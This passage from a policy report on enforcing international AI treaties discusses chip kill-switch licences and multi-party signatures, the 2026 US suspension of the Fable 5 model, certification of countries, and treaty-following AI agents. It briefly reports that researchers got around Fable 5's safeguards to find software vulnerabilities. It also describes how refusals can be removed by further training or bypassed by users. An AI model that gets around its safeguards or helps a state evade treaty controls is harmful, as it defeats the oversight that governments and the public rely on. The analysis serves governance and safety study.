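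Any lock may also have flaws. A government that owns thousands of chips can study them for years, and one design mistake might affect every copy of the lock. Treaty members should therefore treat a working lock as one piece of evidence among several, and keep counting the chips and monitoring the building's power use.

### Who would hold the switch

A manufacturer could issue the licences, but it would have to obey its own government. If only American officials could renew them, the United States could shut down any other member's data centres and keep its own running. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that the company's H20 chip allowed tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips contained a kill switch, and it would have trouble selling them in China if they did.

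A chip can instead require signatures from several parties. If *n* parties hold keys and a renewal needs *k* of them, the number of refusals that stops the chip is:

refusals needed = *n* − *k* + 1

If three of five keyholders must sign, it takes three refusals to block approval, which protects owners from a single hostile government. Requiring all five signatures makes cheating harder, but it lets any one keyholder block approval to extort concessions from the rest.

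Chip locks that needed both American and Chinese signatures would avoid a deadlock in the MIRI draft's council, because either country could stop the other's chips by withholding its signature. Both governments would hesitate to accept the locks for the same reason.

Longer licences would be less frightening, because a government facing a shutdown would have time to negotiate. But a thirty-day licence would last just long enough for 1,000 H100s to finish a forbidden run. A better compromise would be to issue short licences for large clusters and let an agreed list of hospitals and emergency services renew theirs with fewer signatures. Inspectors would then have to make sure nobody trained models on the chips belonging to those services.

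### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government shut off an AI model around the world within hours, without any special hardware. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cyber defenders. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

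The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a particular product. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security. Before this order, however, it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a law on interim controls for emerging technology (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)).

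Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that these provisions covered the case. A customer who queries Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and under BIS's own rules, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. This objection is serious, at least for users inside the United States. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law was not enough.

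The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the government had made its own assessment, but that other departments had not reviewed the letter.

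The suspension was quick because one department made the decision and a company under its jurisdiction obeyed. Anthropic also kept the model on servers it controlled. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and in this case the servers were one. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have achieved almost nothing. The order restricted only the use of two finished models and did not require the company to stop training new ones.

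Nobody outside the government knew what would end the suspension. The letter applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and four members of Congress asked Commerce on 18 June what criteria it would use to lift the suspension (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Customers abroad lost the service though they had broken no rules, and their governments had no say. An AI treaty could let a national regulator act as quickly but less arbitrarily. The regulator could suspend a model at once, but for no more than 14 days unless an independent panel had seen the evidence and agreed.

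### Certifying countries

Refusing to buy from a violator can also put pressure on it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards, check whether each country enforced them, and certify those that did. National regulators would supervise companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

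Proposals to certify countries draw on the international systems for regulating aviation and shipping and for combating money laundering. Certification gives governments a reason to supervise their own developers, since a whole country could lose its certificate because of one badly run laboratory.

Customs officers would have trouble applying the import ban. They could stop a robot that runs on an uncertified model, but they couldn't tell whether a factory had used such a model to design a shirt. A workable ban would probably start with AI services and products that contain a model. The ban would also hurt a violator only if certified countries bought enough from it, and many of those countries would hesitate to withdraw a certificate from the United States or China. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

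### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) suggest using AI agents to help states comply with treaties. States would deploy agents that generally follow their users' instructions but refuse actions that would violate an agreed treaty text. If an official asked such an agent to spread a forbidden training run across sixty rooms of 16 chips each, it should decline. A government that relied on these agents for its research would need human engineers, or agents without the restriction, to break the treaty.

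A ministry that was willing to cheat could probably get AI agents to help it. If it held a model's weights, it could try to remove the model's refusals through further training. Users can also get around safeguards without changing the weights, and Anthropic said during the Fable 5 dispute that perfect resistance to this did not appear possible for any developer. An agent that sees only a small part of the project may not know that it is helping with a violation.

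Inspectors could test whether a declared agent refuses, but they would also need to know that the government was not running a different one elsewhere. The idea is more promising for governments that want to comply but worry that their own ministries or contractors might not. A licensing office could use such an agent to check whether applications for training runs comply with the treaty, with a human official reviewing its refusals.
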